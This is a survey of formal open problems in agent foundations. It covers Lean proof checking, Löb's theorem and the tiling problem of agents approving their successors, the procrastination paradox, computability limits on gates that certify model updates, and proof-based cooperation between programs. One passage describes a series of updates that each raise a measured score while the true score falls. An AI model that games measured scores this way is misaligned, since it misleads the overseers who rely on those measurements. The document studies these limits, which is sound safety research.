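# Formally stated open problems in agent foundations and learning-theoretic alignment

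## What makes an alignment question ready for an automated prover

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what the people responsible for them intend. Most alignment research is experimental, with people training models, testing them and studying the failures. A smaller part is mathematical, and asks questions such as whether an agent can justify trusting a more capable successor, or what a learner can still guarantee when none of the hypotheses it considers is true. Only some of these questions have an exact formal statement, though the rest sound as if they do. This now matters in practice because an automated prover, an AI system that takes a formal statement and returns a proof or refutation that a computer can check, can't work on a question until someone states it formally.

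Most of the questions come from two research programmes. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised agents, including how they reason, choose, trust themselves and model a world that contains them. It took shape in the early 2010s around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its researchers hoped that theorems would expose gaps in the concept of a safe agent. For example, if an idealised agent with unlimited computing power cannot coherently trust its successor, better engineering alone will not solve the problem. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, set out in 2018, aims instead for a theorem that bounds how badly a learning system can do by its user's standards, under assumptions that might realistically be met. In both programmes a theorem covers only the systems that satisfy its hypotheses, and nobody has yet shown that a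 large neural network satisfies the interesting ones.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a proof assistant, a language for writing definitions, statements and proofs so that a computer can check every step. Leo de Moura introduced it in 2013, and its main library, Mathlib, now holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In Lean, a statement is a type, in the programming sense, and a proof is an object of that type, so checking a proof is much like checking that a function declared to return an integer does return one. A small program called the kernel does the checking. The manual *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to construct expressions in Lean's logic and check them. The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person or a language model wrote it.

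A prover's input is usually a Lean file that ends in `sorry`, a placeholder for the missing proof. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) gives the example of a theorem that 2 = 2 with `sorry` as its proof. Lean then shows no goals left, although nothing has been proved, because `sorry` closes any goal, true or false. This lets people write down and share a statement before they have a proof. The prover has to replace `sorry` with a real proof or prove the statement's negation. If it does neither, the attempt shows nothing about whether the statement is true.

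Lean treats `sorry` as an extra axiom, so a list of the axioms a theorem depends on shows whether its proof uses `sorry`. Lean proofs normally depend on at most three standard axioms: a form of the axiom of choice, a rule that equivalent propositions are equal, and a rule for forming quotients. Lean's reference manual warns that Lean cannot check whether new axioms are consistent, and one false axiom makes every statement provable.

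The kernel is software and can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a short spike of them in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Lean's developers already recommended exporting important proofs to several independently written checkers. Breitner has since added one called `con-leche`, which comes with a proof, relative to set theory, that it never accepts a false proof. There is now rather little doubt that a checked proof is valid.

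A proof checker cannot verify that a formal statement expresses the intended claim. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem which asserts that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and any n of at least 3. Lean compiles it. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 refutes it, and a prover would immediately return that refutation, which the kernel would accept. Any number theorist would spot the mistake, because number theorists agree on what Fermat meant. There is no comparable agreement about what "power" or "goal" means, so a mistake in formalising those words could go unnoticed for a long time.

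### Agents, environments and information

Most alignment theorems concern an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation, often with a number called the reward. Formally, an environment is a rule that assigns to every finite history of actions and observations a probability distribution over what comes next. A policy is a rule, possibly random, that gives the agent's next action based on what the agent has observed so far. Utility is a number assigned to a whole history, most often the sum of its rewards, though it can be defined in other ways.

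A Markov decision process is an environment whose future depends only on the present state and action, where the agent can see the state. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) and rewards r(s, a), and it is finite when both sets are finite. Discounting means that a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ times its face value, where γ is the discount factor. The value of a policy π from state s is the expected discounted total:

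V(π, s) = E(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

If γ is below 1 and no reward exceeds R in size, the discounted sum of rewards converges to at most R/(1 − γ) in size. A policy is optimal if its value from every state is at least that of every other policy.

An agent that does not know its environment can start from a prior, which assigns a weight w(ν) to each candidate environment ν. The Bayesian mixture ξ = Σ w(ν)ν averages the candidates' predictions by weight, and Bayes' rule updates the weights with each observation. Realizability is the assumption that the true environment μ is among the hypotheses the learner considers, which for a Bayesian means w(μ) > 0.

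We need three quantities from information theory to measure how much this assumption helps. The entropy of a random quantity X, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x), is its average surprise, which is one bit for a fair coin. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), is the average extra surprise from predicting with Q when the true distribution is P. It is zero only when P and Q agree, and infinite when Q assigns zero probability to an outcome that is possible under P. Mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), is how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X on average.

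The mixture ξ contains the term w(μ)μ, and its other terms cannot be negative, so ξ gives every history at least w(μ) times the probability that μ gives it. Taking logarithms and averaging over histories drawn from μ gives KL(μ‖ξ) ≤ log(1/w(μ)), however long the histories are. The divergence over a long history is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, so the learner's total prediction error is finite for all time. If the true hypothesis has a prior weight of one in a thousand, the total is at most about ten bits. If w(μ) = 0, the bound is infinite. This is a problem for an agent smaller than the world it lives in, and much of the theory of agents is an attempt to do without realizability.

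Regret is how much less reward an agent gets than the best policy would have got in the same environment, so it evaluates decisions, whereas KL divergence evaluates predictions. Theorists usually want regret to grow more slowly than time, so that the average regret per step goes to zero. No agent can achieve this in every environment. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors and can never go back. Behind one door it gets a reward of 1 at every step, and behind the other it gets nothing. The rewarding door is the left one in the first environment and the right one in the second. An agent that picks left with probability p has expected regret (1 − p)T after T steps in the first environment and pT in the second, so its expected regret is at least T/2 in one of them. A claim that an agent has low regret is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the class of environments.

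### Three grades of readiness

A question is ready as stated (grade 1) if every term has one exact definition, so writing it in Lean takes work but no mathematical choices. It needs a choice of definition (grade 2) if it is mathematical but has several non-equivalent formal versions. It is not yet a mathematical statement (grade 3) if a central notion has no accepted formal definition. The line between grades 2 and 3 is sometimes a matter of judgement.

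The grades assess how a problem is stated, not how hard it is to prove. The Riemann hypothesis has been ready for generations, though no one has proved it. A ready problem can also take a lot of work to formalize. Xena describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture that needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, because the library lacks some of the definitions. The conjecture is still grade 1, since geometers agree on those definitions.

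The sentence "Every finite Markov decision process with discount below 1 has a deterministic optimal policy" is ready as stated, although it leaves some details open. It doesn't specify whether the rival policies may randomise or remember the past, or whether the optimal policy may depend on the starting state. Under the strongest reading, which is a textbook theorem, a single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state does at least as well as every policy of any kind from every starting state. The weaker readings follow from this one, so nobody has to choose between them.

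Its proof is short. Let W be any guess at the value of each state, and define an updated guess TW by

(TW)(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) W(s′) }

where the sum runs over next states s′. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, their updates differ by at most γd. Since γ is below 1, repeated updating shrinks all disagreement and converges to one fixed point, whatever the first guess. No policy can earn more than this fixed point, because the maximum already covers every action it could take at every step. A policy that always picks an action attaining the maximum earns exactly that much. With finitely many actions such an action exists, and fixing one choice per state makes the policy deterministic.

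If the discount is 1, the update is no longer a contraction, so this proof fails. A bigger problem is that "value" is no longer defined. In one example, a machine is either running or off. While it is running, the agent can continue, which earns 1 and leaves it running, or quit, which earns 1 and turns it off permanently, with no further reward.

| Meaning of "value" at discount 1 | Carry on for ever | Carry on n times, then quit | The statement, for finite processes in general |
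|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward, with infinity allowed | ∞ | n + 1 | Undefined where gains and losses both continue without end |
| Long-run average reward | 1 | 0 | True, by a different proof |
| Lean's infinite sum over the real numbers | 0 | n + 1 | False |

The bottom row results from Mathlib's convention of assigning the value 0 to an infinite sum of real numbers that does not converge. If someone copies the discounted formula into Lean and sets γ to 1, perpetual reward is therefore worth 0. Carrying on n times and then quitting is worth n + 1, so a longer delay is always better and no policy is optimal. A prover would return a correct refutation, but it would depend on how Lean treats divergent series and have no bearing on agents. The theorem holds for the long-run average, but that measure ranks an agent that wastes its first million steps equal to one that wastes none. Each version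 is ready for a prover once someone has chosen it, so the discount-1 sentence is a good example of grade 2.

"Capable agents seek power" is grade 3. "Capable" might mean optimal at one task or good at many. "Power" might mean the number of outcomes within reach, or the average value an agent could achieve over a range of goals. "Seek" is even less clear, because it may describe what an agent tends to do or why it does it. People have chosen definitions and proved theorems about power-seeking from them. But a prover cannot settle whether those theorems describe the AI systems companies build, so a sceptic can accept every line of a proof and still deny that they do.

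### What provers could do by late 2026

*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, October 2026) treats it as clear that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems", although the seven specialists in formal proof who wrote it mainly wanted to warn against careless mass formalisation. One sign of the change is how fast AI systems turn existing proofs into Lean. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing took about 20 human work-years, as Hales notes, whereas Anthropic's system took 11 days to produce 13 million lines proving Fermat's Last Theorem.

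AI systems have also found proofs that no human had found. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time under an outside force. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that there was no conventional paper in English, only 17 million lines of Lean.

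A day later the Lean community certified the proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains why. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several separate checkers accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that 175,187 modules compiled without error and that the proof relies only on the three standard axioms. Because mathematicians already trusted the statement, they could be sure of the theorem before anyone had digested the argument. Few alignment problems have a statement that is trusted as much, but a proof of one that does could be verified in the same way.

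The largest public collection of statements that need proofs is a benchmark that Google DeepMind maintains with outside contributors. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports 7,559 statements in Lean. Of these, 1,642 are open research conjectures, 2,923 are solved problems, and the rest are supporting material, much of it small tests that the definitions behave correctly. Each open conjecture has `sorry` in place of a proof. A solution counts if Lean's kernel accepts it using only the standard axioms, and someone then checks by hand whether the statement was the intended one. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes formalisation used the benchmark's existing statement with only cosmetic changes.

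In Lean, the formal statement of a question like "what is the smallest n such that…?" has two placeholders, one for the answer and one for the proof that it is right. Lean checks the proof but not whether the answer is informative, so an answer that merely restates the question may pass. Alignment theory has many questions of this kind, such as what is the best regret a learner can guarantee in some class of environments.

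The benchmark also gives a rough measure of how often provers succeed. On a fixed set of 100 statements that are not open, Claude Opus 5 proved 38.6% on its first attempt without tools and 68% when it could use Lean as it worked. On a matching set of 100 open conjectures, early runs on a modest budget proved none. Seventeen have since been marked solved, 13 of them with a formal proof, though three turned out to have been settled already in the literature. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* adds that, as of July 2026, even the most impressive AI results had applied known techniques rather than built new theory. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs came later, and the Lean and Mathlib communities expect mathematicians to find new ideas in the Riemann proof.

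*Formal Conjectures* has 4,689 statements in number theory and 2,372 in combinatorics, with some counted under both. It has 120 under mathematical logic and foundations, the heading nearest to agent foundations. Alignment researchers have started their own collection, the MAIS repository of open problems that accompanies Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*.

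## Löb's theorem and agents that trust their successors

A formal theory T such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers, can express facts about its own proofs. A proof is a finite string of symbols and a number can encode the string, so "some number encodes a proof of φ in T" is a sentence of arithmetic. Logicians write that sentence □φ. It differs from T ⊢ φ, which says from outside the theory that a proof of φ exists. In 1955 Martin Löb proved a theorem that connects the two:

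If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

T proves "if φ has a proof in T, then φ" only for the φ that it already proves. Someone who trusts T will accept that implication for every φ, but T can't prove it in any case where it would be useful.

The proof needs three facts about □, known as the derivability conditions. They hold for PA and for any stronger theory with a computable list of axioms.

- D1: if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.
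- D2: T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- D3: T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

It also needs Gödel's diagonal lemma, which supplies a sentence ψ that is provably equivalent to "if ψ has a proof, then φ".

1. T ⊢ □φ → φ, by assumption.
2. T ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
3. T ⊢ □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from 2 by D1 and D2.
4. T ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from 3 by D2.
5. T ⊢ □ψ → □□ψ, by D3.
6. T ⊢ □ψ → □φ, from 4 and 5.
7. T ⊢ □ψ → φ, from 6 and 1.
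8. T ⊢ ψ, from 7 and 2.
9. T ⊢ □ψ, from 8 by D1.
10. T ⊢ φ, from 7 and 9.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem, as Levine notes. When φ is a contradiction, ⊥, the formula □⊥ → ⊥ means that T cannot prove a contradiction, i.e. that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves its own consistency, then T proves ⊥. Versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, like the one in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), let programs cooperate by proving things about each other.

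### Tiling and the Löbian obstacle

If an AI system designs its own successor, its builders will want whatever made the first system safe to carry over to the second and to later ones. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that a set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties is not motivated to change them, so that they repeat over time as a tile repeats across a plane. The three also want the result to respect what Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named the Vingean principle, that an agent may be unable to predict what its successor will do. The agent must then base its trust on general facts about how the successor makes decisions.

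Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied the simplest case in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent has a theory T and a goal G, for example that a reactor never melts down. It takes an action b only if T ⊢ (b → G), where b also stands for the sentence that the action happens. The proposed successor has the same theory, goal and rule, but a faster computer. The agent tries to approve the successor as follows.

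1. Its own rule requires a proof in T that building the successor leads to G.
2. It can't list what the successor will do. It does know that before taking any action b′ the successor will have found a proof, so □(b′ → G).
3. To get from there to G, it seems to need T ⊢ □(b′ → G) → (b′ → G) for every action b′ open to the successor.
4. By Löb's theorem, T then proves b′ → G for every such b′. All of the successor's options now pass its test, including draining the coolant, so the test filters nothing out.

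If the agent wants to rely on every step of its successor's reasoning, not only its conclusion, it needs T to prove □φ → φ for every φ. One of those sentences is □⊥ → ⊥, and by Löb's theorem, if T proves it, then T is inconsistent and proves everything. This is called the Löbian obstacle. It arises even when nothing is wrong with the successor. Anyone who believes that T is sound (that it proves only truths) can see that the successor's actions will be safe, but an agent that acts only on proofs in T can't use that belief.

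One response is to weaken the axioms for belief. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) observes that the proof above also works if □φ means "the agent believes φ", provided belief obeys the same three conditions and the agent can consider self-referential sentences. The standard logic of belief satisfies the three conditions and also assumes that the agent believes no contradiction. If the agent can consider self-referential sentences, these assumptions together imply that it does believe a contradiction. Ahrenbach proposes two weaker logics that avoid this problem. The same change can't be made for Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent while it acts on proofs in T, because D1 to D3 are theorems about provability in T.

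### Descending theories and an unspecified number

Another approach is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be PA, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus every sentence "if Tₙ proves φ, then φ". All of these theories are sound if PA is. An agent using Tₙ₊₁ can approve a successor that uses Tₙ, and Löb's theorem doesn't interfere because the two theories differ. But each successor is mathematically weaker than its predecessor. A line of agents that starts at Tₙ reaches T₀ after n rebuilds, and the agent using T₀ can't approve a successor even as strong as itself by this method. Starting with a huge n, or extending the list of theories through the infinite ordinals, only delays this, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

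Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft also contains a device called parametric polymorphism, which lets all generations share one theory. It adds to arithmetic a constant κ that stands for an unspecified natural number. The theory, call it U, consists of PA and, for every formula φ(κ), the axiom

if κ > 0 and U proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

Now let the goal be that the reactor stays safe for the next κ steps. The successor starts one step later and acts only on proofs that the reactor stays safe for κ steps from then. Its parent can conclude that the reactor stays safe for κ − 1 of those steps. Adding the present step gives the κ steps of safety that the parent needed to prove.

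U is sound for every value of κ, by induction. The new axioms are vacuously true at κ = 0. If they are all true at κ = k, then everything U proves is true at k. This is what the axioms mean at κ = k + 1, so they are also true there. An outside observer can therefore conclude that the reactor is safe for ever.

This works for goals that can lose a step at each handover, but not for a fixed goal such as finishing a vaccine by a certain date. U can't prove κ > 0, since zero is an allowed value, so a successor's proof of G gives its parent only "if κ > 0, then G". Building a margin into the rule doesn't help. If the successor must prove "if κ > 5, then G", the parent gets "if κ > 6, then G", and the condition gets harder to meet at every handover. Weaver tried a similar device in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). The agents all reason in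 one system but need different degrees of assertibility before they act, and those degrees have no definite values. Weaver thought the problem as posed was unlikely to have any standard solution.

### The procrastination paradox

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows that naive ways round the Löbian obstacle, such as using an infinite chain of theories in which each proves that the next is sound, can let an agent put off an important task for ever. Suppose the task is to press a button once, at any time. Each agent leaves the button alone if it can prove that someone will press it later. Its successor follows the same rule, so if the successor also waits, it will have a proof that someone will press the button later still. Each agent relies on the next one's proof, and nobody ever presses the button.

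Löb's theorem gives a more general version. Suppose PA can verify that every theory Tₙ in the chain contains PA and proves "if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ". Let S be the sentence "every theory in the chain proves φ". If PA proves S, then each Tₙ also proves S, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, and therefore proves φ. Hence S is true. PA can carry out this argument, so PA ⊢ □S → S, and Löb's theorem gives PA ⊢ S. Since φ is arbitrary, every theory in the chain is inconsistent.

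A chain can escape this argument if PA can't verify the pattern, but then its consistency gives little assurance. Take a constant c with the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2, ..., and add the axiom that someone presses the button at step c. Any one proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, and some ordinary number satisfies those, so the theory is consistent. It proves that someone will press the button, yet it rules out every actual step at which that could happen. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the general point that agents who trust their future selves without reason tend to be consistent but unsound.

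### Probability in place of proof

Tarski proved that no consistent theory of arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences, because of liar sentences. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried replacing truth with probability. Their draft *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* proves that a probability distribution P can correctly describe its own values to any finite precision. P assigns probabilities to sentences that may themselves mention P, and whenever a < P(φ) < b, it assigns probability 1 to the sentence "a < P(φ) < b".

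That is still not enough for trust. Let G be the sentence "P(G) < ½". If P(G) were below ½, P would assign probability 1 to "P(G) < ½", which is G itself, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above ½, P would assign probability 1 to "P(G) > ½", which contradicts G, so P(G) would be 0. So P(G) is exactly ½. The sentence "P(G) ≥ ½" is therefore true, but it is the negation of G, so the probability of G conditional on it is zero. An agent that reasons with P therefore can't adopt the rule "if a successor that reasons as I do assigns G probability at least ½, so should I". The existence proof also gives no way to compute P. Logical inductors are computable and regain a form of self-trust in the limit.

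Demski and colleagues start from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. Their agents maximise expected utility using updateless decision theory, which chooses the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. An action is self-modifying if it fixes how the agent will respond to some other observation. Their first theorem covers an agent that picks its whole policy in a single calculation. If only outward behaviour affects utility, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because some policy without self-modification behaves the same way. However, this agent makes no later decisions, so the question of whether it trusts them does not arise.

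Their main theorem is about an agent that chooses one response at a time. It knows that its future self will maximise expected utility but not which action it will choose. Under five assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action, though it may be indifferent. One assumption limits each self-modification to a single future response. The most demanding is, roughly, that the agent values "whatever turns out to be best later" at least as highly as the best specific later action. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and admit that it nearly violates the Vingean principle. They present their results as sketches.

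An unsigned follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, lets the agent misjudge that value by up to ε. The same proof then shows that the agent prefers self-modification by at most ε. The follow-up also argues that a learning agent's average error tends to zero. But the average can tend to zero even if large errors keep recurring, as long as they become rare enough, and a single irreversible self-modification is enough to end the guarantee.

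### Limits from computability

Companies run tests before they replace one model with the next, rather than asking for a proof. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that no automatic gate can accept exactly those updates that are improvements. Its agents are programs, and a program scores 1 if it halts on input 0 with output 1, and 0 otherwise. The current agent scores 0. The proposed update runs the gate on the update's own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it, so it is an improvement exactly when the gate rejects it. The paper also shows that no randomized gate can achieve an error rate of at most one third, and that no program can always find an improvement among the proposals when there is one.

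As Moser and colleagues acknowledge, this is close to Rice's theorem, the classical result that no program can decide nontrivial facts about what arbitrary programs compute. An agent that acts only on proofs can still function under this limit, because it isn't meant to accept every improvement. The Löbian obstacle is a more serious problem for such an agent, since it prevents the agent from approving even a plainly safe successor.

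Moser and colleagues recover their guarantees by limiting the running time and the number of proposals, but only for the score that the gate can measure. They construct a series of updates in which every step raises the measured score and lowers the true one. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces full certification of successors with approximate trust over a bounded horizon. The same kind of drift could undermine that approach if each generation checked only the next.

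Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, asks when an agent can stop consulting its teacher. Lu models the answers available to the agent as an oracle A, a source that a program can query. Lu proves that if an agent can use A to compute every rewrite of itself, including rewrites of the procedure that does the rewriting, then any yes-or-no task it ends up solving was already computable from A. This holds because one machine with access to A can simulate the agent's whole history. The theorem does not limit practical progress, since an agent can keep getting faster at tasks that were already computable from A.

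The theorem about removing the teacher covers a more specific case, in which each input has some yes-or-no features, the correct answer is the parity of an unknown subset of them, and the teacher never errs. The agent can safely drop the teacher exactly when the feature patterns it has asked about span, modulo 2, every pattern that can occur. If the possible patterns span r dimensions, r well-chosen questions are enough, and no deterministic method can guarantee success with fewer. For example, let the features be the last three binary digits of a number, and let the hidden rule be the parity of the last two. If the agent asks about 3, 5 and 6, the third answer adds no information, because the digits of 6 are the sum of those of 3 and 5 modulo 2. The rule "copy the third digit from the right" also fits all three answers, but it disagrees with the hidden rule on 1. If the agent asks about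 1 instead of 6, only the hidden rule fits.

The agent has to know the span in advance, and no program using A can compute it from arbitrary feature code. For example, a feature could equal 1 on input n if a given program with access to A has halted within n steps, and 0 otherwise. Its span has dimension 1 if that program ever halts and 0 if it doesn't, so computing the dimension would solve the halting problem for such programs. Relying on a rule of thumb instead is risky. In one of Lu's experiments, a rule that dropped the teacher once the learner's predictions had settled left an error rate above 2% in 193 of 600 trials.

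Lean has checked part of this theory, with no placeholders and no axioms beyond the standard three. The checked part includes the argument that spanning queries determine every answer, the lower bound on the number of questions, a complete learner for finite families of candidate rules, and a version of the simulation theorem in a formal model of relative computation. Lean has not checked the full protocol for removing the teacher, the final step that connects the impossibility result to the halting problem, or the match between Lu's formal model and standard oracle machines.

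Lu's protocol avoids the Löbian obstacle because the agent is not allowed to rewrite the component that stores the answers and checks the span. In the tiling problem, the agent may replace that component too.

### Open questions

The statements here that are ready as stated (grade 1) have written proofs but still need a machine check. One is Lu's impossibility result that, for every oracle A, no procedure computable from A takes the code of an arbitrary total A-computable map from the natural numbers to {0, 1} and returns the dimension of its span. Two more are Moser and colleagues' results on random gates and on drift, which their Lean files leave out. All the terms are standard in computability theory. Machine-checking the proofs would make them more certain but would not show how often a real test suite approves a bad update.

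The original problem is still open for fixed goals. Is there a sound theory T with a computable list of axioms, and a rule for acting on T's proofs, that would let an agent approve an unlimited line of successors using the same T and rule? The line must always achieve a goal that doesn't shrink at each handover. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *Tiling Agents* raises the related question of when an agent's proof that it will reach its goal means that it will. The original problem needs a choice of definition (grade 2), because someone must specify the environments, the goals and what counts as approving a successor without predicting its actions. If the last condition is too loose, a successor hard-coded to do one harmless thing would count as a solution. A good solution would show that unlimited self-trust is coherent for agents that act on proofs, but not that training produces such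 agents. It also wouldn't give a company any more justification for approving models on test results.

Demski and colleagues suspect that their main theorem still holds under a much weaker limit on self-modification. In one precise version, each self-modifying action can fix any finite number of future responses, and the question is whether the agent still never strictly prefers such an action. This problem is also grade 2, because the agent's probabilities refer to themselves and there is more than one way to model that. If p is an ordinary probability distribution, then "the action with the highest expected utility" refers to one definite action. The agent knows its own decision rule, so it gives that action probability 1 and every alternative probability 0. The expected utility of the alternatives is then undefined. Mathlib would set it to zero, so the comparison between actions would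 depend on whether utilities are positive or negative. A prover could settle that version without resolving the question about trust.

Demski and colleagues also conjecture that a similar theorem holds for agents with limited computing power, which are uncertain even about the consequences of what they already know. They would build such an agent on logical induction, adding conditions that keep its beliefs about quantities consistent with each other and apply its general beliefs to particular cases. This is not yet a mathematical statement (grade 3), because they conjecture only that "some version" of these conditions is enough and have not settled what such an agent observes when it learns something just by thinking longer. Of the problems in this group, this one comes closest to real AI systems, which also have to judge their successors without working out all the consequences. A proof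 would still apply only to systems that maximise expected utility over a stable set of beliefs, which trained language models may not do.

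## Programs that cooperate by proving things about each other

Löb's theorem stops an agent from approving its successor, but it also lets two programs cooperate in a game where cooperation normally fails. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with the row player's first:

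| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would each get 2 if both cooperated.

Now suppose each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code before it acts. A player who switches programs may change the opponent's action too, so defecting is no longer automatically better. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz named the solution concept for this setting "program equilibrium". Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could earn more by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays the same.

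CliqueBot cooperates exactly when its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies therefore cooperate with each other. If one player submits anything else, the other player's CliqueBot defects and the deviating player earns at most 1, so the pair is an equilibrium. The equilibrium is fragile because a stray comment in one copy makes both defect.

### FairBot

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano, Fallenstein et al., 2014) proposed FairBot, a program whose choice depends on what its opponent does rather than how the opponent's code is written. FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. Let φ be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

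1. If PA proves φ, then FairBot finds the proof and cooperates with its copy, which makes φ true.
2. PA can verify step 1 from FairBot's code, so PA ⊢ □φ → φ.
3. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ φ.
4. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

FairBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects. It cooperates only when PA proves that the opponent cooperates, and if PA proves only truths, the opponent does cooperate. A player facing FairBot can therefore never get the payoff of 3, so two FairBots are in equilibrium.

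FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, even though defecting would give it a higher payoff. PrudentBot, from the same paper, also requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot. It searches for the extra proof in a stronger theory, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, because proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires proving that FairBot's search finds nothing, and PA can't prove that without proving its own consistency.

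### Searching only k symbols

No computer could run FairBot as defined, because its search never ends if no proof exists. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies versions whose search is limited, so they always stop. DupocBot(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", checks every proof of at most k symbols and cooperates only if one of them shows that its opponent cooperates with it. CupodBot(k), "cooperate unless proof of defection", checks the same proofs and defects only if one of them shows that its opponent defects against it.

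The limit matters because an agent that finds no proof still has to act. CupodBot(10) cooperates with DefectBot, since ten characters are too few to prove anything about DefectBot. The limit also undermines the FairBot argument, because each step of Löb's proof adds length and the finished proof has to fit within the same k characters.

Critch's bounded Löb theorem deals with this. Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k symbols", and let S be a proof system that extends PA and can write the number k in about log k symbols. Let p(k) be a formula about k, and let f be a computable function that grows faster than log k. (The exact growth needed depends on how much longer a proof gets when S has to verify it.) The published theorem was:

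If S ⊢ for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k), then for some number k̂, S ⊢ for all k > k̂, p(k).

Let f(k) = k, and let p(k) be the statement that DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy. A proof of p(k) in at most k symbols would make both copies cooperate, so the premise holds, and two DupocBots cooperate when k is large enough. The same reasoning shows that two CupodBots defect, even though CupodBot seems more cooperative and never defects against a cooperator. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what two DupocBots would do, around 95% expected the search to end without a proof and both programs to defect.

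Critch also proved that two different programs, even ones written in different languages, will cooperate if each always cooperates when it finds a short enough proof that the other will.

### The gap in the published proof

The proof follows the ten steps of Löb's argument and adds up the lengths of the proofs involved. At one point the total must be less than f(k), which is true for large k because f grows faster than the total. But the argument takes place inside S, so S must be able to prove that inequality, and S can't always prove that a fast-growing function grows quickly.

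In July 2026, Levine was using AI models to audit a list of open problems. While checking the one that became MAIS-01, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis on July 28. The theorem requires what the statement of MAIS-01 calls "internal domination". Judging by the proof, this means that S itself must prove that f outgrows the other terms.

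An example shows that the old hypothesis was too weak. Let p(k) be the statement that no number up to k encodes a proof of a contradiction in S, and define f(k) to be k if p(k) is true and 0 otherwise. If S is consistent, f(k) is always k. S can prove the theorem's premise, because if p(k) is false then f(k) is 0, and no proof has zero symbols. The theorem would then imply that S proves that p(k) holds for all large k. That amounts to S proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. DupocBot avoids the problem because it uses f(k) = k, which S can prove outgrows any fixed power of log k.

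*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a 2026 workshop paper, formalises nine such programs in Lean. According to Levine, it proves a version of Critch's theorem in a purpose-built proof calculus. A stronger version, for a system based on ordinary Peano arithmetic, followed in November.

### A proof system with a symmetry

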